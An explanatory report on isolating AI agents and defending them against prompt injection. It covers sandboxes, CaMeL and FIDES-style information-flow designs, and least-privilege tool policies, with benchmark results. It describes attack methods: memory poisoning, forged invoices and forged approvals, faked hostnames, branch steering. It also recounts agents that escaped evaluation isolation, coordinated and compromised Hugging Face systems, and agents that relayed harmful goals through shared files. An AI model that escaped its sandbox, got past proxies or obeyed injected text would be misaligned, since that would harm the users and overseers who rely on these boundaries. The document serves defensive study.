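AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, runs other companies' agents in a service called AgentCore Runtime. AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents* explains that each user session gets its own microVM. When the session ends, the service shuts the machine down and clears its memory. According to AWS, sessions end by default after 15 minutes without activity or eight hours in total.

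The AWS customer must still close two gaps. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* warns that the service does not check which user a session belongs to, so the customer's own software must do it. A mistake there could put one person into another's session. Any code inside the machine can also obtain the credentials of the agent's role, so a fresh machine gives little protection if that role can read every user's records.

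Ending a session does not always erase an agent's files. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime now supports managed session storage* (March 2026) announced an option that keeps them when a session stops and resumes. This is useful for long coding tasks, but it can also preserve a harmful file.

Agents often keep memories in a separate database, so those memories remain after the machine is destroyed. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives the example of a customer service agent that looks up one user's account balance and later mentions it to another user. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes research that traced such leaks to pooled retrieval, in which a search of the shared memory returns another user's entries. The memory service itself therefore has to keep each user's entries separate.

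Memory can also carry an attack from one session to the next. *AgentCanary* (2026), a security benchmark, planted harmful content in agents' saved memory and then gave them ordinary tasks. The attack worked on most of the models tested, although Claude Opus 4.6 resisted it much better than the others. Many agents trusted their own memory more than new material from outside. A filter that checks only new input may miss this attack because the harmful content was planted in an earlier session.

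State isolation has to cover ordinary files as well as the agent's memory tool. The survey describes an experiment in which researchers gave agents harmful goals, which the agents could save for a later agent to pursue. When the researchers disabled the memory tool, some agents passed the goals on through shared files. For several agents in one container, Anthropic recommends giving each its own working folder and loading its settings separately.

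Many benchmarks cannot detect these failures because they reset the agent between tasks. A deployer can test for leaks by having one test user give the agent a distinctive secret, ending the session, and asking about the secret as a second user.

### What the 84% figure measures

Anthropic reported in *Beyond permission prompts* that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, because commands inside the sandbox can run without approval. This helps because people pay less attention to prompts as they accumulate. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland give the same reason for adding a sandbox to Cursor, a coding agent, in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*.

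The figure measures the reduction in prompts, not safety. A product that approved every command automatically would cut prompts by 100% and offer no protection. Anthropic describes the reduction as safe, but the article gives no rate of harmful actions before and after the change, and no evidence that people answered the remaining prompts more carefully. It also doesn't report how many employees or what kinds of task the figure covers, so other companies may see a different reduction.

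Auto-allow mode removes some approval prompts for actions that could still do damage. A shell command can change files in the project folder without approval, even where Claude Code's own editing tool would have needed it. Whether this risk is acceptable depends on how easily the user could restore the folder.

### What a working sandbox still lets through

An agent can send out any data it can read through any permitted connection. Claude Code's proxy checks the hostname a program requests but by default does not decrypt the traffic, so if a user permits github.com, the agent may be able to upload files to an attacker's account there. The leak from Claude Cowork through Anthropic's own service happened the same way, and Anthropic concluded that permitting a domain grants access to every function available at that domain. A program can also give the proxy a false hostname to reach a site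 the user has not permitted. A proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic can address this, but the operator has to install an extra security certificate in the sandbox and maintain the inspection rules.

An agent that can write to a folder might delete a week's work or insert malicious code that a colleague later runs outside the sandbox. If the agent only has to analyse the files, the operator can make the folder read-only. If it has to edit them, an overlay file system can store its changes in a separate layer until someone accepts or discards them. Claude Cowork also has a mode that lets the agent read and write files but not delete them.

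The boundary may not cover every tool either. Claude Code's command sandbox applies its file blocks and domain list to shell commands, but not to the built-in Read and web tools, which are governed by permission rules instead. Local connectors and hooks run with the user's full access.

Users create further gaps when they exempt programs that do not work in the sandbox, such as Docker, a common tool for running containers. An agent could write the instructions Docker follows, then run Docker outside the sandbox. Anthropic therefore recommends keeping exemptions narrow and, for unattended work, running the whole process inside a boundary.

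Strong isolation can also hide activity from defenders. Many companies install software on employees' computers to detect suspicious behaviour. That software registers Claude Cowork's virtual machine as a single process and cannot monitor activity inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### The July 2026 incident and the need to test

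An operator can also believe that a boundary works when it does not. In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations in which its agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents communicated anyway, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the agents compromised systems at Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

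OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand. A test can show only that a boundary withstood what the testers tried, and these agents tried things the testers had not. An internal team had also seen an agent gain forbidden internet access in late May, but OpenAI did not recognise the wider implications before it resumed the evaluations in July.

METR's account is based on six days of work at OpenAI by three researchers, who relied heavily on AI agents they describe as often unreliable to analyse about 1,300 long transcripts. Their data missed a small part of the activity, but OpenAI's own report supports the main finding. The incident shows that capable agents can defeat isolation that a well-resourced developer had checked. It cannot be used to estimate how often agents escape from ordinary sandboxes, because it mainly involved an unreleased model that OpenAI was running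 with reduced safeguards.

OpenAI has since begun building more isolated sandboxes and adding network controls meant to stop a single compromised component from opening a path to the internet. It is also investing in automated tests that continuously attack its boundaries. A smaller company can start by making its agent try to write outside its folder, read a dummy credential and contact an unlisted site. The company should repeat these tests through every tool the agent has, and whenever the software or its settings change.

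### Isolating the invoice agent

The invoice agent does not need a shell, an employee's laptop or the open web. The company could run it on a remote virtual machine that starts clean for each batch of invoices, with read-only copies of the purchase orders and one folder for its output. A proxy would permit connections only to the mail server, the accounting system, the bank and the model provider. The agent would keep no notes between batches, so a hostile instruction in one invoice could not affect later batches through its memory. But a false bank account it had entered in the supplier records would remain, because those records are outside the machine. The isolation would stop a malicious invoice from sending the inbox to an attacker's website, but the agent could still email the same messages to the attacker or pay up to $20,000 a day to the wrong account, because the proxy allows connections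 to the mail server and the bank.

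## Keep untrusted content away from decisions

A sandbox limits what an agent's actions can affect, but the same model still reads a hostile invoice and decides whom to pay. A second kind of partitioning splits the agent into a part that reads untrusted content but cannot act and a part that chooses actions without seeing that content.

### The two-model design of 2023

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed an early version with three components. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes values between the two models.

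Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it, stores it as `$VAR1` and passes only that name to the privileged model. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as `$VAR2` and shows it to the user when the privileged model instructs it to. If the email contains an order to delete the inbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model has no tools. The one exception is that the quarantined model may pass an answer from a fixed list, such as "invoice" or "not an invoice", back to the privileged model, because the controller can check that the answer is on the list.

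Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It is harder to build than an ordinary agent and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection.

The two-model design also has a flaw, which Debenedetti and colleagues, working with Google DeepMind, described in 2025. In their example, a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to extract the address from the notes. Anyone who can edit the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address, and the agent then sends the document there while following its plan exactly. The design protects the control flow (which steps run, and in what order) but not the data flow (which values go into those steps).

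### CaMeL and one false invoice

Debenedetti and colleagues built a system called CaMeL to protect both. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works:

1. The privileged model sees only the user's request and turns it into a program in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
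3. When the program needs a value from untrusted text, a quarantined model without tools extracts it in a declared format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it. A value derived from another value inherits its tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. It can let the call run, block it or ask the user.

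Suppose an accountant tells the invoice agent to pay today's invoice from a supplier called Northgate Paper. The privileged model might write this program:

```
invoice = get_latest_invoice(sender="Northgate Paper")
amount  = ask_quarantined("What is the total due?", invoice, Number)
account = ask_quarantined("Which account should we pay?", invoice, AccountNumber)
pay(account, amount)
```

An attacker has added hidden text to the invoice, stating that Northgate has changed banks, giving the attacker's account number and telling the agent to forward the inbox to an outside address. That last instruction has no effect because the program contains no such step. The quarantined model accepts the false account number and returns it in the correct format. But the interpreter has tagged the number as coming from the invoice, and the policy for `pay` accepts only accounts from the company's supplier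 records, so the interpreter stops the payment or asks the accountant.

A better program would take the account from the supplier records and pay the real supplier without interrupting anyone. This works only if the agent cannot edit those records, or if the records also store the tags.

The amount needs a different rule. It has to come from the invoice, so a policy that accepted only trusted values would block every payment. The company could instead allow any amount up to the unpaid balance on the purchase order. A dishonest supplier could still overcharge within that balance.

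Strict rules also block some legitimate payments. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a fixed list of permitted payees on a set of banking tasks. The list blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 100% to 80%.

### Simpler patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. The two-model design is one of the six, and CaMeL is an example of another, called "code-then-execute". The other four are simpler, and each gives up some flexibility.

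| Pattern | How it works | What the agent gives up | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Reacting to results, or doing anything not on the list | Trigger a listed action, if the attacker is the user |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Changing the plan because of what it reads | Change the content of a planned call, such as the text of an email |
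| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a narrow answer, which software or another model combines with the rest | Passing on free text or comparing whole documents | Falsify the answer about the attacker's own document |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt once the model has turned it into, say, a database query | Using the details of the prompt in the reply | Influence the query |

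Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply map-reduce to an agent that searches a folder for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department. An isolated model reads each file and returns only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can still end up in the email, but its author could have achieved the same by writing an ordinary invoice.

Plan-then-execute and CaMeL both suit paying invoices, since every invoice goes through the same steps. None of these patterns fits a general-purpose assistant well. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think such assistants are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on the current kind of language model.

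### Information-flow labels in FIDES

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s that labels data and restricts where it can go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses the same technique.

Each FIDES label has two parts. The integrity part records whether the data is trusted, and the confidentiality part lists who may read it. New data takes on the restrictions of everything that went into it. If Ana, Ben and Chen may read one document and Ben, Chen and Dee may read another, only Ben and Chen may read a summary of both. If either document is untrusted, the summary is untrusted too.

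FIDES uses these labels to enforce two basic policies. A consequential action, such as a payment, may run only if no untrusted data influenced it. A tool may send data only to people allowed to read it.

These rules soon stop an ordinary agent from working. Once the model has read one untrusted email, its whole context counts as untrusted, and every later payment or calendar entry fails the check. FIDES therefore hides a value in a variable whenever reading it would make the context's label stricter. The model can still pass the variable to a tool or use a quarantined model to query its contents.

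For example, a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The planning model only needs to know whether there is a request. A quarantined model answers yes or no, then puts the meeting's details into a second variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. A yes-or-no answer is one bit, which is too little to hold an instruction, so a policy can allow it to influence the next step. An attacker could still cause a false "yes" and put an unwanted meeting in the calendar.

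FIDES is more flexible than CaMeL because it plans one step at a time. Its model can also read the full text stored in a variable, but the context then becomes untrusted, which limits what the model can do afterwards.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging. Its security tests place injections in the data the agent reads. Costa and colleagues ran FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. *SecureClaw* (2026), *Kairos* (2026) and *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which each propose a rival defence, later ran CaMeL on the same benchmark. SecureClaw and Kairos also tested Progent, which checks each tool call against a written policy but does not hide untrusted text from the model.

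| Agent | Tested by | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | Costa and colleagues | 152 | 70–99%, depending on the setting |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | Costa and colleagues | 0 | 20–73% |
| FIDES without policy checks | Costa and colleagues | 21 | 50–65% |
| FIDES with policy checks | Costa and colleagues | 0 | 41–59% |
| CaMeL | *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 30% |
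| CaMeL | *Kairos* | 0.2–0.4% | 38–40% |
| CaMeL | *Agent-Sentry* (with a second benchmark, AgentDyn) | 0.7% | 31% |
| Progent | *SecureClaw* | 24 of 629 (3.8%) | 61% |
| Progent | *Kairos* | 5–12% | 78–82% |

These designs stop almost every attack in the benchmark, but the agent completes far fewer tasks. In the banking setting, the ordinary agent completed 99% of tasks, but only 38% once Costa and colleagues added label checks. FIDES, which hides untrusted values in variables, completed 53%. Stronger models recover some of the loss, and newer ones may recover more. In the travel setting, FIDES completed 41% of tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with OpenAI's o1.

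The zeros for FIDES depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, which a company cannot do for attacks it has not seen. They also removed cases that AgentDojo had wrongly counted as successful attacks. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports another such case, in which an agent booked the hotel its user wanted but quoted a review naming the attacker's hotel, and AgentDojo counted the mention as a successful attack. CaMeL's few recorded failures may include similar cases.

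The task-completion figures are also uncertain. Progent completed 61% of tasks in one test and about 80% in another, so the results depend on the models and setup. The CaMeL figures come from papers that promote rival systems, though all three papers found that it completed between 30% and 40% of tasks. CaMeL was also slow, with about six times Progent's latency in Agent-Sentry's test.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that such comparisons are unfair to the secure designs because they let the undefended agent act freely, whereas real products often ask a person before each consequential action. The researchers therefore counted the AgentDojo tasks that each agent could finish without asking anyone. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, an agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24% of tasks alone. FIDES,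 which had to ask only when an action failed a policy check, finished 50%. An improved version that tells the model about the labels and policies finished 59%.

On this measure, a secure design lets an agent do more work unsupervised. The result depends on the assumption that an action needs no human approval once it passes the policy check. That assumption is reasonable for prompt injection, but the check does not catch a model that misunderstands its task, as Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge.

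Newer models also resist AgentDojo's standard attacks better. In the aiAuthZ test, two 2026 models with no added defence each resisted all 20 banking attacks they faced. Against these attacks, a secure design can make an agent complete fewer tasks without preventing any harm. However, an attacker who adapts to the target can do much better than a fixed test suggests, as a later experiment on an email assistant shows.

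### Browsers and desktops

CaMeL plans before it reads anything untrusted, but an agent using a website has to see the page before it can click. The page may mix the site's own buttons with reviews and advertisements written by strangers. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) replaces the untrusted regions with placeholders such as "user comment". If the agent needs information from a masked region, a quarantined model answers with a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list. On ten test websites, three models completed about as many tasks with masking as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. None of the injections in a separate test succeeded.

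*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this method under the stricter assumption that an attacker fully controls the output of any model that reads the attacker's text. The test used 28 purpose-built, linked websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. Between 5% and 7% of attacks still succeeded against masking, because a false number or choice could influence the agent's next action.

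Their own system, SPIDES, adds labels like those in FIDES. It blocked every attack, and agents using it completed 67–86% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model. With two of the five models, they completed more tasks than agents with no defence. One reason is that the models' built-in safety filters sometimes refused to process login details, which SPIDES hid from the main model. Each completed task involved an average of 1.84 approval requests, and the test assumed that the person always answered correctly. Some attacks might succeed if the approver is careless.

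Both systems need someone to label the untrusted parts of each page. Nikolić and colleagues labelled GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit by hand and needed only 15 to 30 rules per site. They also showed that a model can infer the labels from a page's structure, although errors weaken the guarantee. SPIDES relies on the operators of trusted sites to provide labels and, contrary to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, treats unlabelled content on those sites as trusted and public. An operator who forgets to label a new comment section therefore exposes the agent to it.

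Agents that control a whole desktop are harder to protect, because they work from screenshots and the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) have the privileged model write a complete plan in advance, with branches for what might appear on the screen, such as closing a cookie banner if there is one. These plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo.

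Foerster and colleagues tested the method on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. With one plan per task, it completed 28% of the tasks that an undefended Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent had solved. With five plans per task, at least one worked for 57% of them, but a real user would need a way to choose the right one. The method used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it sent the full history to the planning model at every step.

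A fixed plan does not stop what Foerster and colleagues call "branch steering". In one attack, an advertisement imitates a cookie banner. The plan says to close cookie banners, so the agent clicks the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site. The attacker makes the agent take an existing branch at the wrong moment, without adding a step to the plan. Foerster and colleagues tried checking the page's code and asking a second model, but versions of the attack got past both.

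### Limits of the guarantee

If the labels, policy and interpreter are all correct, untrusted text cannot add a step to CaMeL's program or supply a value where the policy requires a trusted one, however persuasive the text is. Several kinds of harm are still possible.

**False information can pass through a permitted field.** If an agent is allowed to email a summary of untrusted messages, an attacker can make the summary wrong or empty. The planted note in *SkillSafetyBench* could distort a fraud report in the same way.

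**An agent's actions can reveal private information.** FIDES controls the data that an agent sends directly, but not what others can infer from which tools the agent uses. If the agent contacts a lender only when the company is short of cash, the contact itself reveals the shortage.

**Attackers may reach trusted inputs.** CaMeL and FIDES treat the user's request and the tool descriptions as trusted. If a user pastes a malicious paragraph into the request, the planning model receives it directly.

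**The policy can be wrong.** Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that users have to write and maintain CaMeL's policies. A rule that trusts any address in the company directory fails if outsiders can add addresses to the directory. *CaMeLoT* (2026) proposes checking CaMeL's behaviour before a program runs, but this can only test rules that someone thought to write.

**Protecting each agent separately is not enough when agents exchange messages.** *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) shows that an injection read by one CaMeL agent can influence the control flow of another.

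Open-ended tasks pose a more basic problem, because the untrusted content may define the task. If a user says "do the tasks on my to-do list", the agent cannot plan until it has read the list, and other people may have added to it. Christodorescu and colleagues give a milder example, in which an agent asked to summarise a software issue finds that the issue depends on another and usefully summarises both.

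Costa and colleagues classified 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks as dependent on data in this way, compared with 5% of its office tasks. Many banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocked these tasks as intended. A company can estimate how many tasks its own agent could no longer complete by counting those with steps that depend on what an outsider wrote.

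One way around the problem is to let the user mark the content as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues describe an email that lists ten tasks. The user can approve the email once instead of approving each action separately. That saves time, but the agent then treats any instruction hidden in the email as trusted too.

### Will agents always fall for prompt injection?

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that separating instructions from data addresses only part of the problem. For example, an email might request a travel refund and say that the head of department has approved it. The agent has to decide whether that claim is true. An agent that ignores all such claims will also ignore real approvals.

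The paper supports this with a simple proof. If an agent sees the same evidence whether an approval is real or invented by an attacker, it must act with the same probability, *p*, in both cases. It therefore carries out the attack with probability *p* and refuses the real request with probability 1 − *p*. An agent that falls for only 5% of such attacks must refuse 95% of the matching real requests.

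The proof applies only when an agent faces such a pair of situations, which depends on what the agent can verify. If it can look up the approval in a system that only department heads can edit, it can tell the two situations apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge this but expect unverifiable claims to become more common as agents work more independently. The proof also applies to people, since an employee who sees only the email cannot tell the two situations apart either.

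Their experiments show how well false claims work on agents that read untrusted text directly. They tested an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user had not authorised it to send anything. Ordinary test emails made it send a message in under 1% of cases. An attacking model that could revise its emails after each failure succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, most often by inventing an earlier message in which the user gave permission. Two detectors of injected text did little better than chance, or worse, at distinguishing emails that falsely claimed authority from ordinary ones.

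These results support isolation more than they undermine it. In a CaMeL-style design, the planning model would never read the forged message, so the message could not add a step that sends an email. One objection is that isolation also stops the agent from acting on real approvals, but a CaMeL policy can refer uncertain cases to the user, so a real approval may be delayed but not lost.

The paper supports a narrower conclusion than its title suggests. An agent that must act on claims it cannot check will sometimes be fooled or sometimes refuse a legitimate request, and no separation of models can prevent both. A company can avoid many of these errors by giving the agent a reliable way to check. For instance, nothing in an email can prove that Northgate Paper has changed its bank account, but an employee can call Northgate on the number already in the supplier records. This takes one call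 per change of account, and the agent can then pay later invoices using the updated record.

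## Limit what each tool may do

An agent can misread a genuine invoice, and a payment tool that accepts any supplier and any amount will carry out the mistake. Least privilege limits what each tool can do. A designer first chooses the agent's tools, separates read access from write access, restricts the arguments of each call, and then writes rules that allow, escalate or block the remaining calls.

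### Narrowing the tools

According to *PRISM* (2026), which proposes sorting an agent's permissions into roles, mainstream agent systems grant access once per session and list every tool from every connected server in the prompt. The software then has no access decisions to make while the agent works, but the agent holds tools that its task never needs. When *PRISM* gave each task a narrower role, the blast radius fell to 15.9% of its level under full access, by the paper's own measure, and the agents completed 78.2% of their tasks.

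A designer could instead leave the broad tools connected and tell the model to prefer narrow ones. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models choose between tools in 544 simulated tasks. Each task offered three narrow tools and three broad ones, and any of the six could do the job. For a question about a calendar, a narrow tool might read only the calendar, while a broad one could also open email and files. The researchers also made narrow tools fail with temporary errors, such as a lost connection.

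Six of the eleven models used a broad tool in more than 30% of tasks while a narrow one was still untried. GPT-5.2 did so in under 10%, but it chose broad tools more often after failures. It chose one immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Instructions in the prompt helped less once tools began to fail. Newer models may choose better, but designers can prevent any model from choosing a broad tool by leaving it out.

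Training has a similar limit. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model to avoid unnecessary access, and the share of test runs in which it went beyond its task fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. But on the benchmark from Yang and colleagues, the model chose broad tools about as often as before unless the prompt reminded it not to. Tu and Tu recommend such training in addition to enforced limits.

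A deployer can find out which permissions a task needs by borrowing a method from *Aletheia* (2026), which looks for excessive permissions in the rule files that coding agents follow. The method is to run a task, remove one permission and run the task again. If the task still succeeds, the permission may be unnecessary. Two permissions can cover the same folder, and removing only one then changes nothing, so a deployer should leave each unneeded permission out while testing the next.

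The second step is to separate reading from writing. If a connector to the accounting system can both look up and edit supplier records, the invoice agent should get only the lookup. Read access also needs limits. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats the amount of data a tool returns as a separate level of least privilege. The invoice agent's lookup could return one order's items and unpaid balance instead of the supplier's whole price list, which leaves less data for an attacker to steal through an injection.

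The third limit is on the arguments a tool accepts. *PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, gives the example of a user whose task is to transfer $100 to Bob. OAuth, a common standard for giving one service access to another, usually grants permission to make transfers, but the task implies only permission to make that one. For other tools, the argument to restrict might be a folder or a recipient. Sometimes the designer can remove the argument. If the payment tool takes a supplier's name and looks up the bank account in the supplier records, the agent cannot pass it an account number from a false invoice.

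Limiting one tool achieves little if another tool can cause the same harm. Tu and Tu note that an agent may get around a block on a command by editing a file. The designer should therefore start from each harmful effect and check every tool that could produce it.

### A policy for the invoice agent

The last step is a policy that determines whether each call runs, waits for a person's approval or fails. The policy also needs a default for calls that no rule covers. AWS offers a policy service for agents, with rules written in a language called Cedar. Cedar blocks any call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides any rule that permits it. In AWS's example, a refund agent may issue refunds below $500, so the service should reject a test call for $750.

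A short policy for the invoice agent might look like this:

```
allow  read_messages(folder)
         if folder is "Invoices"
allow  look_up_order(order)
         if order is open
allow  pay(supplier, order, amount)
         if order is open and belongs to supplier
         and amount is at most the unpaid balance of order
         and amount is at most $2,000
ask    pay(supplier, order, amount)
         if supplier is on file and the rule above does not fit
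deny   pay(supplier, order, amount)
         if the day's payments would exceed $20,000
deny   everything else
```

As in Cedar, a specific deny rule overrides the others. Three calls show how the policy works:

1. **Allowed.** Northgate Paper bills $640 against order 1182, which has $900 unpaid. The agent calls `pay("Northgate Paper", 1182, 640)`. Every condition of the allow rule holds, so the payment goes out and the unpaid balance falls to $260.
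2. **Escalated.** The agent notices that the document-signing subscription is about to lapse and calls `pay` for $480 without an order number. The supplier is on file but there is no order, so the payment waits for an accountant.
3. **Blocked.** Hidden text in an invoice tells the agent to forward the inbox to an outside address, and the agent calls `send_email`. No rule mentions that tool, so the default blocks the call. The software returns an error explaining the refusal, and the agent can carry on with the other invoices.

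The software has to read the order and its balance from the company's own records, because a manipulated agent could state any figure. The balance also caps the total paid on an order, which the $2,000 limit can't do alone because an agent could split a large payment into many small ones. If the agent tries to pay the $640 invoice twice, the second payment exceeds the remaining $260 and goes to the accountant.

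This policy lets small payments through without human approval, although the agent has all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. The company relies on the policy as the "reliable check" that the rule allows in place of human approval. The policy is a reasonable defence against false bank accounts and invented suppliers, but it does not stop Northgate from billing for paper it never delivered, because none of its rules checks for delivery.

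Some harm comes from combining calls that are each permitted. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read customer records and send email. If it emails an outside address just after reading those records, the result may be a data breach. A policy can forbid such combinations. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a ban on holding certain permissions together, applied before each task began, using tasks from an invented company. In three departments, the ban removed 11.5–13.6% of the risk-weighted access but blocked 6–31% of legitimate tasks. Noyan concludes that software should enforce such bans during the task, based on what the agent has already done.

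### Who can write the rules

A developer can write the policy before release and test it carefully. *AGENTCAP* (2026) did this for the AgentDojo benchmark. Its policies match every tool to an action, a resource and the kinds of task that may use it, and they stayed fixed throughout the tests. The policy writers worked from the benchmark's task descriptions, but a product's developer has no such list of customers' future requests. *SkillScope* (2026) points out that the same action can be legitimate in one task and excessive in another. A fixed rule that ignores the task must either permit the action in both or block it in both.

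Users' preferences vary too much to provide a good default for what data an agent may access. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) asked people to make 20 decisions about data that an imagined assistant requested. A quarter of the requests included data that the task did not need. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses the results, reports that the 203 US participants differed widely. The same person might also share their location with one app and refuse it to another. Users would therefore have to write many rules, and few want to answer a long questionnaire before using an assistant.

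Administrators know the company's limits and can impose them on everyone. AWS lets them describe a rule in plain English, drafts the formal version, and automatically checks whether it is too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. The check can catch a rule that will never apply, but a person still has to judge whether $2,000 is a sensible limit for paper. Administrators also tend to write rules for a whole role, which covers far more than any single task.

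A model can read each task and write a policy for it. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* tests this with AuthBench, a set of 120 terminal tasks in which the model must decide which files the agent may read, change or run. According to Tu and Tu's summary, leading models can withhold access that a task requires while granting access it does not. An attacker may also have influenced the task description the model works from.

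Several parties can write the rules for an agent's tools if the order of authority is clear. In Progent, the policy system that SecureClaw and Kairos tested on AgentDojo, an organisation, a developer and a user can each add a layer of fixed rules, but a lower layer cannot permit what a higher one forbids. A model then writes task-specific rules within those limits.

### Progent: a model writes the rules and software checks the changes

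In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a model drafts the first policy from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted. Ordinary software then checks every tool call and its arguments against the policy and blocks any call that no rule allows.

The policy often has to change during the task. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The agent finds the email, in which Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes a second policy that adds tools for reading email and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the account name, a third policy restricts Slack messages to that account.

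Shi and colleagues let a new policy take effect automatically only if it allows no tool call that the old one blocked. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, searches for a call that the new policy allows but the old one blocks. If one exists, the change needs approval. The Slack restriction therefore takes effect automatically, while the extra tools need approval. If one of the recent emails tricks the model into adding a tool for sending email, that change also needs approval, and the approver can refuse it.

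In the main tests, the agent and the policy writer both ran on GPT-4o, and the researchers approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another injection benchmark with ten scenarios, Progent cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Because nobody refused an expansion, these figures mainly reflect how well GPT-4o drafted the rules. With the first policy and no updates, 2.5% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded.

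Refusing every policy expansion gave the best security of the automatic settings. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, but the researchers assumed that this reviewer would always reject a malicious recipient. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have had few to read.

SecureClaw and Kairos measured higher attack rates for Progent on AgentDojo, between 3.8% and 12%. Different models and settings may explain part of the gap. Shi and colleagues also left out two attacks that only steer the agent towards another legitimate hotel, which they consider outside Progent's scope. Progent does not stop an attack that stays within the access the task needs, or one that only changes what the agent writes to its user. On ASB, most failures involved malicious tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools, so a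 deployer should also control which tools can be added to the list.

### SEAgent: fixed labels on every tool

Under mandatory access control, a central policy sets what each program may access, and the program cannot change that policy. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to agents in a system called SEAgent. Fixed labels on each tool record whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive its effects are, and whether its results are trustworthy and private. SEAgent tracks how information moves between tools, agents and databases during a task. One rule blocks any write or execution of moderate or high sensitivity that follows unfiltered material from outside.

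Ji and colleagues had a model propose the labels, which people then corrected. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39% of the time against an undefended agent and never against SEAgent. On a different benchmark, API-Bank, SEAgent wrongly blocked two of 214 tasks, both because the agent had consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment.

The low false-alarm rate may not hold for other work, because the researchers did not report how many ordinary AgentDojo tasks SEAgent completed. If the company labelled the invoice agent's inbox as unfiltered outside material, the rule would block every payment that followed an invoice. The company could change "deny" to "ask", but an accountant would then have to approve every payment.

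Progent's argument limits suit the invoice agent better because that agent's payments always depend on outside text. SEAgent's labels suit an agent that often reads the web and seldom needs to change anything afterwards. SEAgent allows any call that matches no rule, which goes against Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. When a SEAgent rule asks the user what to do, one of the possible answers creates a permanent exception.

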